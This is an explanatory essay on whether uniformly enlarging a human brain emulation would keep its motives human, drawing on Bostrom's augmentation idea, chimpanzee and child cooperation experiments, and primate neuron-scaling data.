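# Does a larger brain keep the same motives? What ape and human brains show about enlarging a brain emulation

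## The claim about enlarged emulations and why apes bear on it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a brain into a computer. The copy, called an emulation, would be a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. The idea interests some people who worry about the safety of advanced AI, because an emulation of a decent person would presumably start out with that person's values, and nobody would have to work out how to write human values in code. Its operators could then make it more capable, for instance by giving it more neurons. No one can yet test whether it would still want what people want after that, but there is a rough precedent. The human brain is more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's and, by neuron count, looks much like an enlarged version of other primates' brains, yet humans and other apes want different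 things.

### What would count as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if its outputs match those of the target system. An emulation must also reproduce the internal causal dynamics that generate those outputs, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

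Having the right number of neurons isn't enough for a viable emulation either. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, describes a model with 86 billion neurons, the human number, that researchers at Fudan University ran in 2024. They extrapolated its wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real figure. Schons thinks a viable emulation also needs an accurate wiring diagram, some of the brain's non-neuronal cells, wiring that changes with experience, and modulatory systems such as hormones.

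That last item matters a great deal for motives. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemical signals that change how whole populations of neurons respond, and they are much of what makes things feel worth pursuing. Current models mostly leave them out, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A copy that reproduced the brain's problem-solving parts accurately and the rest crudely might reason well but want very little that a person wants. So any claim about enlargement has to assume that the copy was faithful before it was enlarged.

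Zanichelli and colleagues report that by September 2025 no one had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. They also report that the largest map of individual connections in a human brain covered about one cubic millimetre. Schons thinks the first human brain running on a computer is likely within the next few decades, though not the next few years.

### Augmentation, and the assumption inside it

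The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed augmentation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as one of four ways to give a very capable AI acceptable motives. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, explains all four. In the other three, programmers design the motives of a new system by writing in the right values directly, restricting the AI to caring about a small domain, or giving it a procedure for working out what to value. Augmentation instead starts with a creature whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human being, and raises its intelligence.

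Developers may not get to choose whether to use augmentation. If the first superintelligence is an AI programmed from scratch, there is no creature to augment. If enhancing existing minds is the only route to superintelligence, augmentation is the only method available.

The strategy needs the motives to survive the enhancement. For the kind of enhancement at issue here, that comes to the following claim:

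> Uniform enlargement of a human emulation leaves its goals human.

Uniform enlargement means multiplying every part of the brain by the same factor without altering its design.

Nobody seems to have defended this claim explicitly. The strongest similar claim is in *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post uses the term for any superhuman mind whose functional architecture closely resembles the human brain's, including emulations that gain intelligence "by increasing the number of neurons". It claims that such minds solve both the problem of controlling an AI and the alignment problem (getting an AI to want what its makers intend) by "avoiding them entirely". But it offers no argument that adding neurons leaves values unchanged, and it does not specify whether all parts of the brain should be enlarged in proportion.

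Other writers make more limited claims, which cover the emulation as copied but not what happens once someone enlarges it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists inherited human values among Bostrom's reasons for thinking emulation a safer path, and adds that the emulation may also inherit aggression and power-seeking. It also mentions a workshop that ranked emulation as potentially neuroscience's most impactful contribution to AI safety, but also the least feasible. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a 2017 paper by Eth, who thought emulation was likely to be the best path to safe advanced AI, especially if the brains emulated were those of particularly moral people.

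*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* comes closer. It grants that a true human emulation could raise its own intelligence by modifying itself and then help protect humanity from AI, but argues that partial progress would speed up dangerous AI first. That protection depends on the emulation still caring about humanity after the modifications.

The most careful wording of the claim is in *Superintelligence 14*, a summary from a reading group on Bostrom's book. It gives emulations as an example of augmentation because they are likely to have human desires "(at least at the start)", and later suggests the likely motivations of drastically augmented emulations as a research topic. The claim is therefore best described as an assumption of augmentation that people have mostly relied on without arguing for it. Objections to augmentation as a whole include Bostrom and Sandberg's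 warning, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, that interventions in complex evolved systems often fail or backfire.

Even a "uniform" enlargement cannot keep every ratio fixed. Suppose an engineer doubles the number of neurons in every region. If each neuron keeps the same number of connections, any two neurons are half as likely to be connected. If the engineer instead preserves the original likelihood, each neuron needs twice as many connections, and the total number of connections quadruples. The engineer therefore has to decide which ratios count as part of the design.

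### Drive, goal and capacity

The claim also depends on what "goals" means, so it helps to distinguish goals from drives and capacity. A drive is an inborn tendency to find something, such as food, company or threat, rewarding or aversive. A goal is an outcome that an individual pursues because of learning or reasoning. Capacity is what the individual can do to reach that outcome.

A person at the office gets hungry at half past five. The hunger is a drive, and getting to the bakery before it closes at six is a goal. Knowing the way, keeping track of the time and leaving the office biscuits alone depend on capacity.

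If this person gained a much better memory and more foresight, she might start shopping on Sundays and never run to the bakery again. Her goal and behaviour would have changed, but her hunger would be the same. A drug that suppressed her appetite would also end the bakery trips, but it would do so by reducing her hunger. Someone who saw only that the trips had stopped could not tell which change had occurred, and researchers who compare the behaviour of apes and humans often face the same problem.

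A more useful reading of "its goals stay human" is that an enlarged emulation keeps the same drives, and that its new goals are ones that human drives could lead a more able person to adopt. The phrase cannot mean that the list of goals stays the same, because an enlarged emulation could achieve more outcomes and would almost certainly pursue some that no ordinary person has thought of. Here, "motive" means either a drive or a goal when the difference does not matter.

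### What growth does to proportions

Brains in nature rarely grow uniformly. Biologists describe the relation between a part and the whole with a power law,

$$y = a\,x^b,$$

where $x$ is the size of the whole brain, $y$ is the size of the part, $a$ is a constant that sets the part's starting size, and the exponent $b$ says how fast the part grows relative to the whole. Dividing by $x$ gives the part's share of the brain, $a\,x^{b-1}$. With $b = 1$ the $x$ drops out and the share is constant. With $b$ below 1 the share falls as the brain grows, even though the part itself gets bigger.

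Suppose a brain of 100 units contains a part of 10 units, and the whole brain then grows eightfold, to 800 units:

| Exponent $b$ | Size of the part afterwards | Its share of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 40 | 5% |
| 1 | 80 | 10% |
| 4/3 | 160 | 20% |

The shift is smaller if the brain is enlarged less or the exponent is nearer to 1. If a brain grows by a factor of 3.5, about the ratio of a human's brain to a chimpanzee's, an exponent of 0.8 reduces a 10% share to roughly 7.8%. Because shares must add up to 100%, the other parts together gain what that part loses.

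Uniform enlargement is the special case in which every part has an exponent of 1. In allometric scaling, the parts have different exponents, so proportions shift as the whole grows. In mosaic evolution, one region changes independently of the others. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope $b$, and mosaic evolution appears as a species whose region is well above or below the line for its relatives.

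Even among humans, larger brains have relatively more of the cortex that integrates information and relatively less area for basic sensory, motor and emotion processing, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A large human brain therefore differs from a small one with every part multiplied by the same number. An engineer could in principle enlarge every part of an emulation by the same factor (an exponent of 1). Brain parts didn't have to evolve in fixed proportion, which is one reason the ape comparison needs care.

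### The apes

The great apes are orangutans, gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and humans. The dates below are approximate because DNA estimates depend on assumed mutation rates and generation lengths. The brain volumes are rounded adult averages.

| Ape | Split from the human lineage (million years ago) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | | 1,350 |
| Chimpanzee | 5–8 | 390 |
| Bonobo | 5–8 | 350 |
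| Gorilla | 8–11 | 500 |
| Orangutan | 12–19 | 400 |

Chimpanzees and bonobos split from each other between one and two million years ago, after their lineage had separated from ours. Both therefore separated from us at the same time and are equally close relatives of ours.

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that was neither, and both lineages have been evolving for equally long since they split. A difference in motives between the two could therefore have arisen in either lineage. Nearly all of the brain enlargement, however, happened in the human lineage, most of it within the past two to three million years. Three million years ago, members of that lineage still had brains of around 400 to 500 cm³, in the range of living apes.

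### The parts of the brain that matter here

Only five names are necessary to follow the evidence.

- The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. It handles perception, language and planning, and a good deal of the reasoning that turns drives into goals.
- The cerebellum sits at the back, underneath the cortex. It fine-tunes movement and contributes to some kinds of thinking.
- The striatum lies deep in the brain. It is rich in dopamine and links reward to the choice of action.
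- The amygdala, a small cluster of cells on each side, responds to threat and to other things of emotional importance.
- The hypothalamus, smaller still, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature, sex and the release of many hormones.

The striatum, amygdala and hypothalamus lie below the cortex, and several such subcortical structures produce or regulate drives. This division of roles is rough, because the cortex also influences what people find rewarding, but it shows why exponents could matter for motives. If the cortex grew fourfold and the hypothalamus only twofold, the drives might all remain while their influence on behaviour changed. Their influence might also stay the same, since a regulator does not obviously have to grow in proportion to what it regulates, and anatomy alone cannot settle which would happen.

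### The form of the test

The comparison is easiest to judge as if it were an experiment. Brain enlargement is the treatment and motives are the outcome. The result to explain is the motivational gap, meaning the differences in motives between humans and other living apes. Everything else that changed alongside brain size is a confounder, because it could have produced the gap without enlargement.

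A clean experiment would be to enlarge the brain of the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees uniformly, raise the animal in its usual surroundings and see what it wanted. But the human lineage acquired a larger brain together with altered reward chemistry, new versions of genes, a longer childhood, a different body and diet, and eventually language and culture. Natural selection could also act on motives directly. If individuals who cared more about sharing food left more surviving children, that drive would have spread whether or not brains were growing. An enlarged emulation would not go through this selection for number of offspring.

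It is also unclear whether the change from ape to human brains matches the enlargement an engineer would make. If the human brain did not grow uniformly, a difference in motives might come from the shift in proportions, which an engineer could avoid. The evolutionary change also started from an ape and ended at a human, whereas the emulation would start from a human and grow to sizes that no primate brain has reached.

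The fact that humans have bigger brains than apes and different motives is therefore compatible with the claim being true or false. Testing the claim requires cases in which brain size changed but little else did, or in which motives changed but brain size did not.

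## What humans want that other apes do not

The ape comparison is relevant to enlarged emulations only if humans and other apes want different things. They do, but less than one might expect. Nearly all the well-studied differences are about how individuals treat each other, and researchers still disagree about several.

### The drives that humans and apes share

Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans*, infers that humans and the other great apes share the drives to find food, find mates and escape predators, along with fear, anger, happiness, sadness and surprise. He also lists some shared social motives, including staying with the group, looking after children and retaliating against aggressors. Tomasello is a psychologist who has compared apes with young children for decades, and he took part in many of the experiments below.

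An interest in company is one of the drives humans share with chimpanzees. Mulholland, Neal Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Are conspecific social videos rewarding to chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)?*, gave 85 captive chimpanzees a touchscreen showing a green circle. Touching the circle played a 15-second clip, which was the only reward. In some sessions the clips showed other chimpanzees, and in others they showed things like vehicles, people or other animals. The chimpanzees touched the screen more often when the clips showed chimpanzees, and they watched more of those clips too. They also looked more at still pictures of other chimpanzees, but didn't touch the screen more often to see them.

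The other apes also differ from one another in their social motives. Tomasello notes that orangutans, which are fairly solitary, are less motivated to do things in a group, and that gorillas, which live in harems, have less need of allies. But their brains are in the same size range as a chimpanzee's, so social motives can change without a threefold change in brain size.

### Four kinds of cooperative motive

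Tomasello thinks humans evolved a further set of cooperative motives on top of the shared ones. He classifies them by how a person weighs her own interests against those of others:

- You > me: concern for another individual, as in helping someone or telling her something useful.
- You = me: equality between partners, including fairness and a sense of what each deserves.
- We > me: obligation to a joint activity, with guilt for letting a partner down and resentment when a partner does it to you.
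- WE > me: commitment to the whole cultural group, including its norms and one's reputation in it.

He also has two smaller categories, one for identifying with the group (WE = me) and one for favouring it over outsiders (WE > they). His review mostly gives the direction of each experimental result and not the number of subjects, so it's better evidence that a difference exists than of how large the difference is.

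The clearest evidence on concern for others comes from an experiment by Bullinger and colleagues, in which young children and chimpanzees could point out a hidden tool to an experimenter. In one condition the experimenter would use the tool to get a reward for the subject, and in the other the experimenter would keep the reward. The children pointed reliably in both conditions, but the chimpanzees did so only when they would get the reward. The gesture was the same in both conditions, so the chimpanzees were evidently able to point but had less interest in doing it for someone else.

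Hepach and colleagues studied the same motive by measuring pupils, which widen with arousal. Children's pupils widened when they saw an adult who needed help, and returned to normal whether the child or a third person helped. Chimpanzees were more satisfied when they did the helping themselves. Tomasello infers that a chimpanzee partly wants credit for helping, which could bring it friends and favours later, while a child wants the other person to be helped, no matter who does it.

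A third experiment is harder to interpret. A subject watched someone reach for a tool that the subject knew was broken, while a working tool lay nearby. Chimpanzees fetched the broken tool, while three-year-olds fetched the working one. Children may care more about the other person's real needs, but they may also be better at noticing when someone is making a mistake, which would be a difference in capacity, not motive.

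Hamann and colleagues had pairs of children and pairs of chimpanzees work together to obtain food, then arranged for one partner to end up with most of it. Children who got the larger share often gave up just enough to make the shares equal, but chimpanzees did not. In related studies by Melis and colleagues, children rewarded partners who had worked more than they rewarded free riders, while chimpanzees did not distinguish between the two. Chimpanzees are generally reluctant to part with food, though, so the first experiment measures possessiveness as well as fairness.

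Some researchers have argued that other primates have a sense of fairness, because capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees sometimes refuse a reward when a partner gets a better one. According to Tomasello, six laboratories failed to replicate the capuchin result under stricter controls, and three studies from one laboratory failed to replicate the chimpanzee result.

In the experiments on obligation, two partners had to cooperate to get rewards, and one got hers first, which gave her a chance to desert the other. Chimpanzees stopped cooperating once they had their own reward, while young children carried on until their partner had hers. Warneken and colleagues also found that chimpanzees lost interest in joint games that had no reward, although MacLean and Hare later found chimpanzees and bonobos that would play some cooperative games with humans. A child who keeps working for her partner might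 feel obliged to, or she might enjoy the activity. Children protest when a partner quits and apologize when they quit themselves, which makes obligation more plausible. But these responses are mostly verbal, so apes couldn't produce them whatever they felt.

To test commitment to the group, Haun and Tomasello let great apes and two-year-olds work out how to get a reward from a device. Each subject then watched three members of its own species get the same reward from the device in a different way. The apes kept to their own method, but most of the children switched to the one they had watched. Engelmann and colleagues tested concern for reputation. Five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child was watching, but an audience made no difference to chimpanzees.

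Neither of these quite tests loyalty. The loyalty experiments put children into groups by giving them T-shirts of the same colour, and the children stuck with their group even when this meant losing a game. Tomasello's review describes no comparable experiment on apes. Chimpanzees patrol their borders and sometimes attack their neighbours, so hostility to outsiders isn't uniquely human. But only humans seem to treat a stranger as one of their own because she shares their customs.

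It's also unclear how many of these differences need a new drive. An animal that wants allies, as chimpanzees do, might start to manage its reputation without any new drive once it can work out what others think of it. Conformity could arise similarly in an animal that wants company and learns that those who fit in get more of it. The pointing result is harder to explain this way, because those chimpanzees could already do what the task required.

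### Do chimpanzees care what a partner gets?

Other experiments, especially those on prosocial choice, have produced conflicting results. In a prosocial-choice test, an animal chooses between two options that give it the same reward, one of which also feeds a partner. Because the animal loses nothing by feeding the partner, even a weak concern for the partner should affect its choices.

In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) let 18 chimpanzees at two sites choose between pulling two handles or two hoses. One delivered food to both the chooser and a chimpanzee next door, and the other delivered food only to the chooser. As a control, the chooser made the same choice with nobody next door.

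| Site | Chimpanzees choosing | Generous choices when alone | Generous choices with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 7 | 56% | 58% |
| Texas | 11 | 48% | 48% |

None of the 18 chimpanzees chose the generous option significantly more often when a partner was present. Silk and colleagues calculated that if a chimpanzee had been 15% more likely to choose generously with a partner present, they would have had only a 3.5% chance of missing the difference in Louisiana and a 0.2% chance in Texas. The position of the food affected the chimpanzees' choices more than the partner did. In Louisiana, the odds of a generous choice nearly doubled when the generous option was on the right.

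*Spontaneous prosocial choice by chimpanzees* (Horner, Carter and colleagues, 2011) reported the opposite result, using a simpler method. Seven females, each tested with three different partners, picked tokens from a container and exchanged them for food. One kind of token fed only the chooser and the other fed both animals. According to Scientific American's *On the Origin of Cooperative Species*, there were 30 tokens and the two animals sat facing each other. The chimpanzees favoured the token that fed both when a partner was present. They chose it more often after the partner had drawn attention to itself, and less often if the partner harassed them.

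The New York Times (2011) reported that the highest rate of generous choices among these chimpanzees was 66.7%, so Sauciuc and Persson (2023) overstate the result when they write, in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, that the chimpanzees "overwhelmingly favoured" the generous option. Tomasello told the newspaper that the results were uninterpretable because the researchers had run the control sessions last, when the chimpanzees might have been tired of choosing the generous token.

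Other prosocial-choice experiments, from before and after 2011, haven't settled the matter:

- Vonk, Brosnan and colleagues (2008), in *Chimpanzees do not take advantage of very low cost opportunities*, tested two populations and again found no generosity.
- *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees* (2014) describes chimpanzees that seemed slightly generous but were in fact drawn to wherever there was more food.
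- University of Birmingham's *Chimpanzees are 'indifferent' when it comes to altruism* describes two experiments from 2016 in which chimpanzees could control a peer's access to food. They were neither helpful nor spiteful.
- *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees* (2018) reports generous choices in 79% of trials, but between mothers and their offspring. The same animals preferred a selfish option to one that fed only the other.

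Children don't do especially well on this test either. Sauciuc and Persson describe a study in which 18-month-olds chose at random and two-year-olds were generous only if the adult partner said she wanted the food. In other studies, children didn't choose generously until they were seven. If the test often fails to detect generosity in five-year-olds, we can learn little from a chimpanzee's failure about how chimpanzees differ from humans. The most likely explanation is that chimpanzees have some concern for what a partner gets, but that it is weak and easily overridden by the details of the task.

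### Fairness in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people routinely turn down offers of less than 20% of the sum, giving up money rather than accepting unfair treatment.

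Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, ran a version of the game with 11 chimpanzees and ten raisins. The proposer chose between two trays with preset splits and pulled one halfway. The responder could pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or refuse by doing nothing for a minute. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder. The split on the other tray varied from game to game.

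| Other tray (proposer/responder) | How often proposers chose 8/2 | How often responders refused 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 75% | 5% |
| 2/8 | 87% | 7% |
| 8/2 | 100% | 11% |
| 10/0 | 54% | 14% |

Human adults refuse the 8/2 split most often when the proposer could have offered 5/5, and hardly ever when the alternative was 10/0. The chimpanzees' refusals tended slightly in the opposite direction, but the differences between games weren't significant. The chimpanzees also rarely got upset, with displays or tantrums in under 2% of trials, all from one animal in one session. In an earlier study, the same chimpanzees had reacted that way 40% of the time when they lost food.

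*Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game* (Proctor, Williamson and colleagues, 2013) used tokens instead of trays. One token split six pieces of food equally, and the other gave five to the proposer and one to the responder. The proposer passed a token to the responder, who had to hand it to the experimenter before either of them got anything. In a comparison condition, the partner had no say. All four chimpanzee proposers preferred the unequal token in that condition and chose the equal one more often when they needed their partner's cooperation. Two of the four chose the equal token more often than chance. Children aged three to five, ten in each condition, shifted in the same direction.

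Proctor and colleagues also criticised the earlier experiment. Its responders had accepted 56% of offers that gave them nothing, which makes no sense for a rational maximizer and suggests that they either misunderstood the task or couldn't stop themselves from pulling. Jensen and colleagues had found some evidence of the second problem, since the chimpanzees held back only about 64% of the time when pulling would bring no food. Humans also have trouble holding back. In one study that Proctor and colleagues cite, people accepted most offers when they had to wait a minute to refuse.

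But the token experiment doesn't show that chimpanzees dislike unfairness. No responder of either species refused an offer, and nobody had taught them that they could. The proposers became more generous only when their partner could block the deal, so they may just have been prudent. One chimpanzee responder spat water at her partner three times and hit the mesh between them twice, which would give a self-interested proposer a reason to be careful. The two experiments therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Neither found a chimpanzee that would give up food to punish an unfair split, though neither tested this very well.

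### Helping, understanding and waiting

Chimpanzees look most like children in how they help others. Felix Warneken and Tomasello found that children as young as 14 months will pick up an object that an adult is trying to reach, and that by about 18 months they help with harder problems, such as opening a cabinet door. They help without a reward, even if they have to stop doing something they enjoy. Chimpanzees in similar experiments also fetched objects without a reward, and Sauciuc and Persson note that both human-raised and wild-born animals did this. Chimpanzees have also unlocked doors for each other and handed each other tools.

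Chimpanzees do seem to need more prompting to help than humans do. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (2024) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees could remove a peg to release a reward to another chimpanzee, and did so more often when the recipient was actively asking for it. They may have a different motive, wanting to satisfy requests rather than needs, or they may not notice a need until somebody points it out. Among the other apes, *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* (2016) cites a test in which only orangutans handed tools to distressed partners. Orangutans live mostly alone, so this result is hard to reconcile with any simple link between sociable living and helpfulness.

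Chimpanzees may also judge helpful behaviour much as humans do. Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025), in *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, showed four chimpanzees and 16 students short clips of one animal or person doing something to another, ranging from hitting to grooming. The participants then touched whichever of the two they liked. Both species were slightly more likely to choose the actor when the action was kinder, and the researchers found no difference between the species. They suggest that humans and chimpanzees perceive such acts similarly but differ in what they do about them. The experiment is weak support for this, because it tested only four chimpanzees and even the humans showed no strong preference for kind actors, which people clearly do have in ordinary life.

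Some differences that look like differences in motive are differences in ability. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about three quarters right and the apes about a third. Children that age already have brains more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, so the extra tissue had not yet made them better at everything. A social advantage this large could also affect the experiments on motives, because an animal that doesn't recognize what its partner needs will look as if it doesn't care.

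Chimpanzees can be more patient than humans when the reward is food. Alexandra Rosati and colleagues offered chimpanzees and human adults a choice between two pieces of food immediately and six pieces after two minutes. The chimpanzees waited in 72% of trials and the humans in only 19%. The same humans were more willing to wait for money. People can wait years for things they care about, so their impatience for food probably reflects how little a snack matters to a well-fed adult. A test of self-control therefore partly measures how much the subject wants the reward.

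### How much is culture and captivity?

The most general objection to the claim that humans and other apes have different motives is that the experiments compare captive apes with children from rich Western countries. Sauciuc and Persson argue that researchers have mistaken the habits of one kind of human society and the limits of one kind of ape upbringing for the nature of each species.

Human behaviour varies a lot between cultures. As Proctor and colleagues recount, the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offer their partners an average of 58% in the ultimatum game. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, make the lowest offers of any population tested, although they share food in daily life. An inborn sense of fairness might still contribute to both results, but the split that people consider fair looks like a learned goal.

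Groups of chimpanzees can differ just as strikingly. Sauciuc and Persson describe an experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues at a sanctuary, where chimpanzees could hold down a button that supplied juice to others but not to themselves. They pressed more as the study went on, and less if the juice flowed where it was of no use. The three groups differed significantly in how much they gave, and the more tolerant groups gave more. Upbringing also matters. Apes with long exposure to people are better at following a pointing finger. Another study compared joint attention (attending to something together with a partner) in human and chimpanzee infants, with infants of each species raised in three different settings, and found that the two species' ranges overlapped.

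Tomasello and others who think the gap is inborn can reply that much of the human pattern appears very early. Before they can talk, infants point to show adults where a lost object is. They also point at things just to share their interest, and aren't satisfied unless the adult responds with enthusiasm. Children help others by 14 months, well before anyone could have taught them a moral rule. If culture created these motives, it would have to work very quickly.

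This is a good reply for helping, informing and sharing interest, but it's less convincing for the rest of the list. Children begin to enforce norms at around three and to give things up for others at four or five, after years of adults telling them to share. Even a 14-month-old has spent her whole life among people who help and praise her, and most of the infants in these studies were Western.

Captivity is also unlikely to explain everything. Brocard and colleagues point out that captive chimpanzees might be less helpful because they don't depend on each other for survival, but that humans help even strangers they don't depend on. Wild apes share food, especially meat after a group hunt, but usually one animal just lets another take some. People give each other food all the time, while by Sauciuc and Persson's count, actively handing it over makes up only 1–4% of the food sharing observed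 in chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans.

Wild chimpanzees also adopt orphans, console the victims of fights and warn group members who haven't noticed a danger. Sauciuc and Persson accept that human and chimpanzee cooperation have diverged considerably, but they dispute that the divide is radical. The evidence mostly supports their objection. Humans and chimpanzees seem to differ mainly in how strong their cooperative motives are and how many situations bring them out.

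The table separates differences in drives from differences that greater capacity could produce from the same drives, because that distinction is the important one for an enlarged emulation. A difference counts as a difference in drives if it appears early, without a reward, and in tasks that both species can do. Several entries are partly guesswork, because no experiment has distinguished between the two explanations.

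| What differs in humans | Drive, goal or capacity | How secure |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting others to get help, whoever gives it | Drive | Fairly secure, from few direct comparisons |
| Telling others useful things | Drive | Secure as a difference of degree; wild chimpanzees do warn each other |
| Sharing interest for its own sake | Drive | Moderate; infants vary between cultures and overlap with chimpanzees |
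| Feeding a partner at no cost | Drive | Disputed; young children often fail the same test |
| Dividing joint earnings equally | Drive, with a learned goal for what counts as fair | Moderate |
| Refusing unfair offers at a cost | Goal, perhaps resting on a drive | Secure in human adults; poorly tested in chimpanzees |
| Feeling obliged to a partner | Drive and capacity | Moderate; much of the evidence is verbal |
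| Conforming to the majority | Drive or goal | Moderate |
| Managing one's reputation | Probably a goal that needs extra capacity | Tentative |
| Loyalty to strangers in one's own group | Drive and learned goal | Secure in humans; lacks a matching ape experiment |
| Learning from others and reading their intentions | Capacity | Secure for the groups tested; upbringing affects the size of the difference |
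| Waiting for a larger reward | Capacity, mixed with how much the reward matters | No general human advantage; chimpanzees waited longer for food |

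## Neuron numbers and wiring in a larger primate brain

The case for calling the human brain an enlarged primate brain depends mainly on neuron counts, and good counts are recent. For half a century, most neuroscientists believed that the human brain had about 100 billion neurons and a trillion glial cells, which support neurons (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016, *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells in the Human Brain*). In 2007, Herculano-Houzel asked senior neuroscientists where these figures came from, and none could name an original source (Herculano-Houzel, 2009, *The Human Brain in Numbers*).

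### Counting neurons in a dissolved brain

Neurons are packed much more densely in some parts of the brain than in others, so counting them in a few slices can give a total that is far wrong. The usual remedy, stereology, samples very thin slices of the brain according to a plan, which can take a week or more for one mouse brain. Herculano-Houzel and Lent (2005), in *Isotropic Fractionator*, introduced a faster method that removes the unevenness by dissolving the tissue. Every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so the method can count cells by counting nuclei.

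1. The researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into its main parts and weigh each part.
2. They grind up one part in a detergent solution. The detergent breaks the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei intact, so the part becomes a soup of loose nuclei.
3. They record the volume of the soup, add a dye that makes DNA glow, and shake it until the nuclei spread evenly.
4. They count the glowing nuclei in at least four tiny samples under a microscope. The average number per millilitre, multiplied by the total volume, gives the number of cells.
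5. They add an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein that occurs in the nuclei of most neurons but not in other cells. The share of nuclei that it marks is the share of cells that are neurons.

Suppose a structure makes 1,000 millilitres of soup, and a sample of 100 nanolitres (a ten-thousandth of a millilitre) contains 150 nuclei. The soup then has 1.5 million nuclei per millilitre, or 1.5 billion in total. If 40% of them carry NeuN, the structure had 600 million neurons.

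The samples are small but consistent. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), the researchers kept each sample between 60 and 300 nuclei. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (2014), which applied the method to pigs and other hoofed animals, reports that the standard deviation between samples from one structure was usually at most 10% of the average and never above 15%.

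Dissolving a structure erases where its neurons were, so regions can be counted separately only if they were cut apart first. Most published counts divide the brain into the cortex, the cerebellum and a remainder made up of the brainstem, the striatum and the diencephalon (the region that includes the hypothalamus). This makes the counts less useful for studying motives, because neurons in the hypothalamus and striatum are included in the same total as those that control breathing.

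The antibody also misses a few types of neuron, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (2017) treats these as too few to affect the totals. Stereology, which estimates cell numbers from brain slices, provides a partial check. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (2014) reports such estimates for four Danish brains and concludes that the soup method's human total, excluding the cerebellum, is within the normal range.

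### The scaling rules for primates and rodents

Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2007) studied only six primate species in *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains*. They found that primate brains grow roughly in step with their number of neurons, whereas rodent brains follow a very different rule. The primate relationships held when Gabi, Collins and colleagues (2010) added more species in *Cellular Scaling Rules for the Brains of an Extended Number of Primate Species*.

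Both rules are power laws,

$$M = a\,N^b,$$

where $M$ is the mass of the brain or of one structure and $N$ is the number of neurons in it. Here $b$ describes how quickly a structure gets heavier as it gains neurons, not how a part compares with the whole brain. Herculano-Houzel gives these exponents:

| Structure | Primates | Rodents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1.056 | 1.550 |
| Cortex | 1.077 | 1.744 |
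| Cerebellum | 0.990 | 1.372 |
| Remainder | 1.013 | 1.153 |

An exponent of 1 means that the mass per neuron stays constant as the number of neurons grows, and an exponent above 1 means that it increases. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another primate's is about 11 times as heavy, while the same increase makes a rodent brain 35 times as heavy. Since the density of glial and other cells hardly varies between species, Herculano-Houzel infers that neurons, including the cell body and all its branches, are bigger in larger rodent brains.

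Primates therefore fit many more neurons into the same space. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams but has 3.7 billion.

These figures are enough to make a rough prediction about humans. If a capuchin's brain grew to 1,500 grams along the primate line, it would have

$$N = 3.7 \times \left(\frac{1500}{52}\right)^{1/1.056} \approx 89 \text{ billion neurons.}$$

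The same calculation for the capybara, with the rodent exponent, gives only 11 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel used all the species in each group instead of one, and got 93 billion for the primate brain and 12 billion for the rodent brain. She left humans out when fitting the primate exponents, so the human count is a fair test of the prediction. The actual count, an average from four men, was 86 billion.

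| Part | Human mass | Human neurons | Expected in a 1.5 kg primate brain | Expected in a 1.5 kg rodent brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 93 billion | 12 billion |
| Cortex | 1,233 g | 16 billion | 25 billion | 2 billion |
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 69 billion | 61 billion | 10 billion |
| Remainder | about 120 g | 0.69 billion | – | – |

The result rules out the rodent scaling rule for the human brain. Under that rule, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms, nearly four times as much as a blue whale's brain.

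The description "a primate brain of its size" fits the human brain as a whole better than it fits the cortex. The total number of neurons is within 8% of the primate rule's prediction, but the cortex has 36% fewer than expected. Herculano-Houzel calls this "slightly below expectations", which seems to understate the gap. Part of the shortfall is because the human cortex is lighter than she predicted. But even at its actual mass, the primate exponent would give it about 22 billion neurons, well above the actual 16 billion. The total is still close to the prediction because the cerebellum, which has 80% of the brain's neurons, has slightly more than expected.

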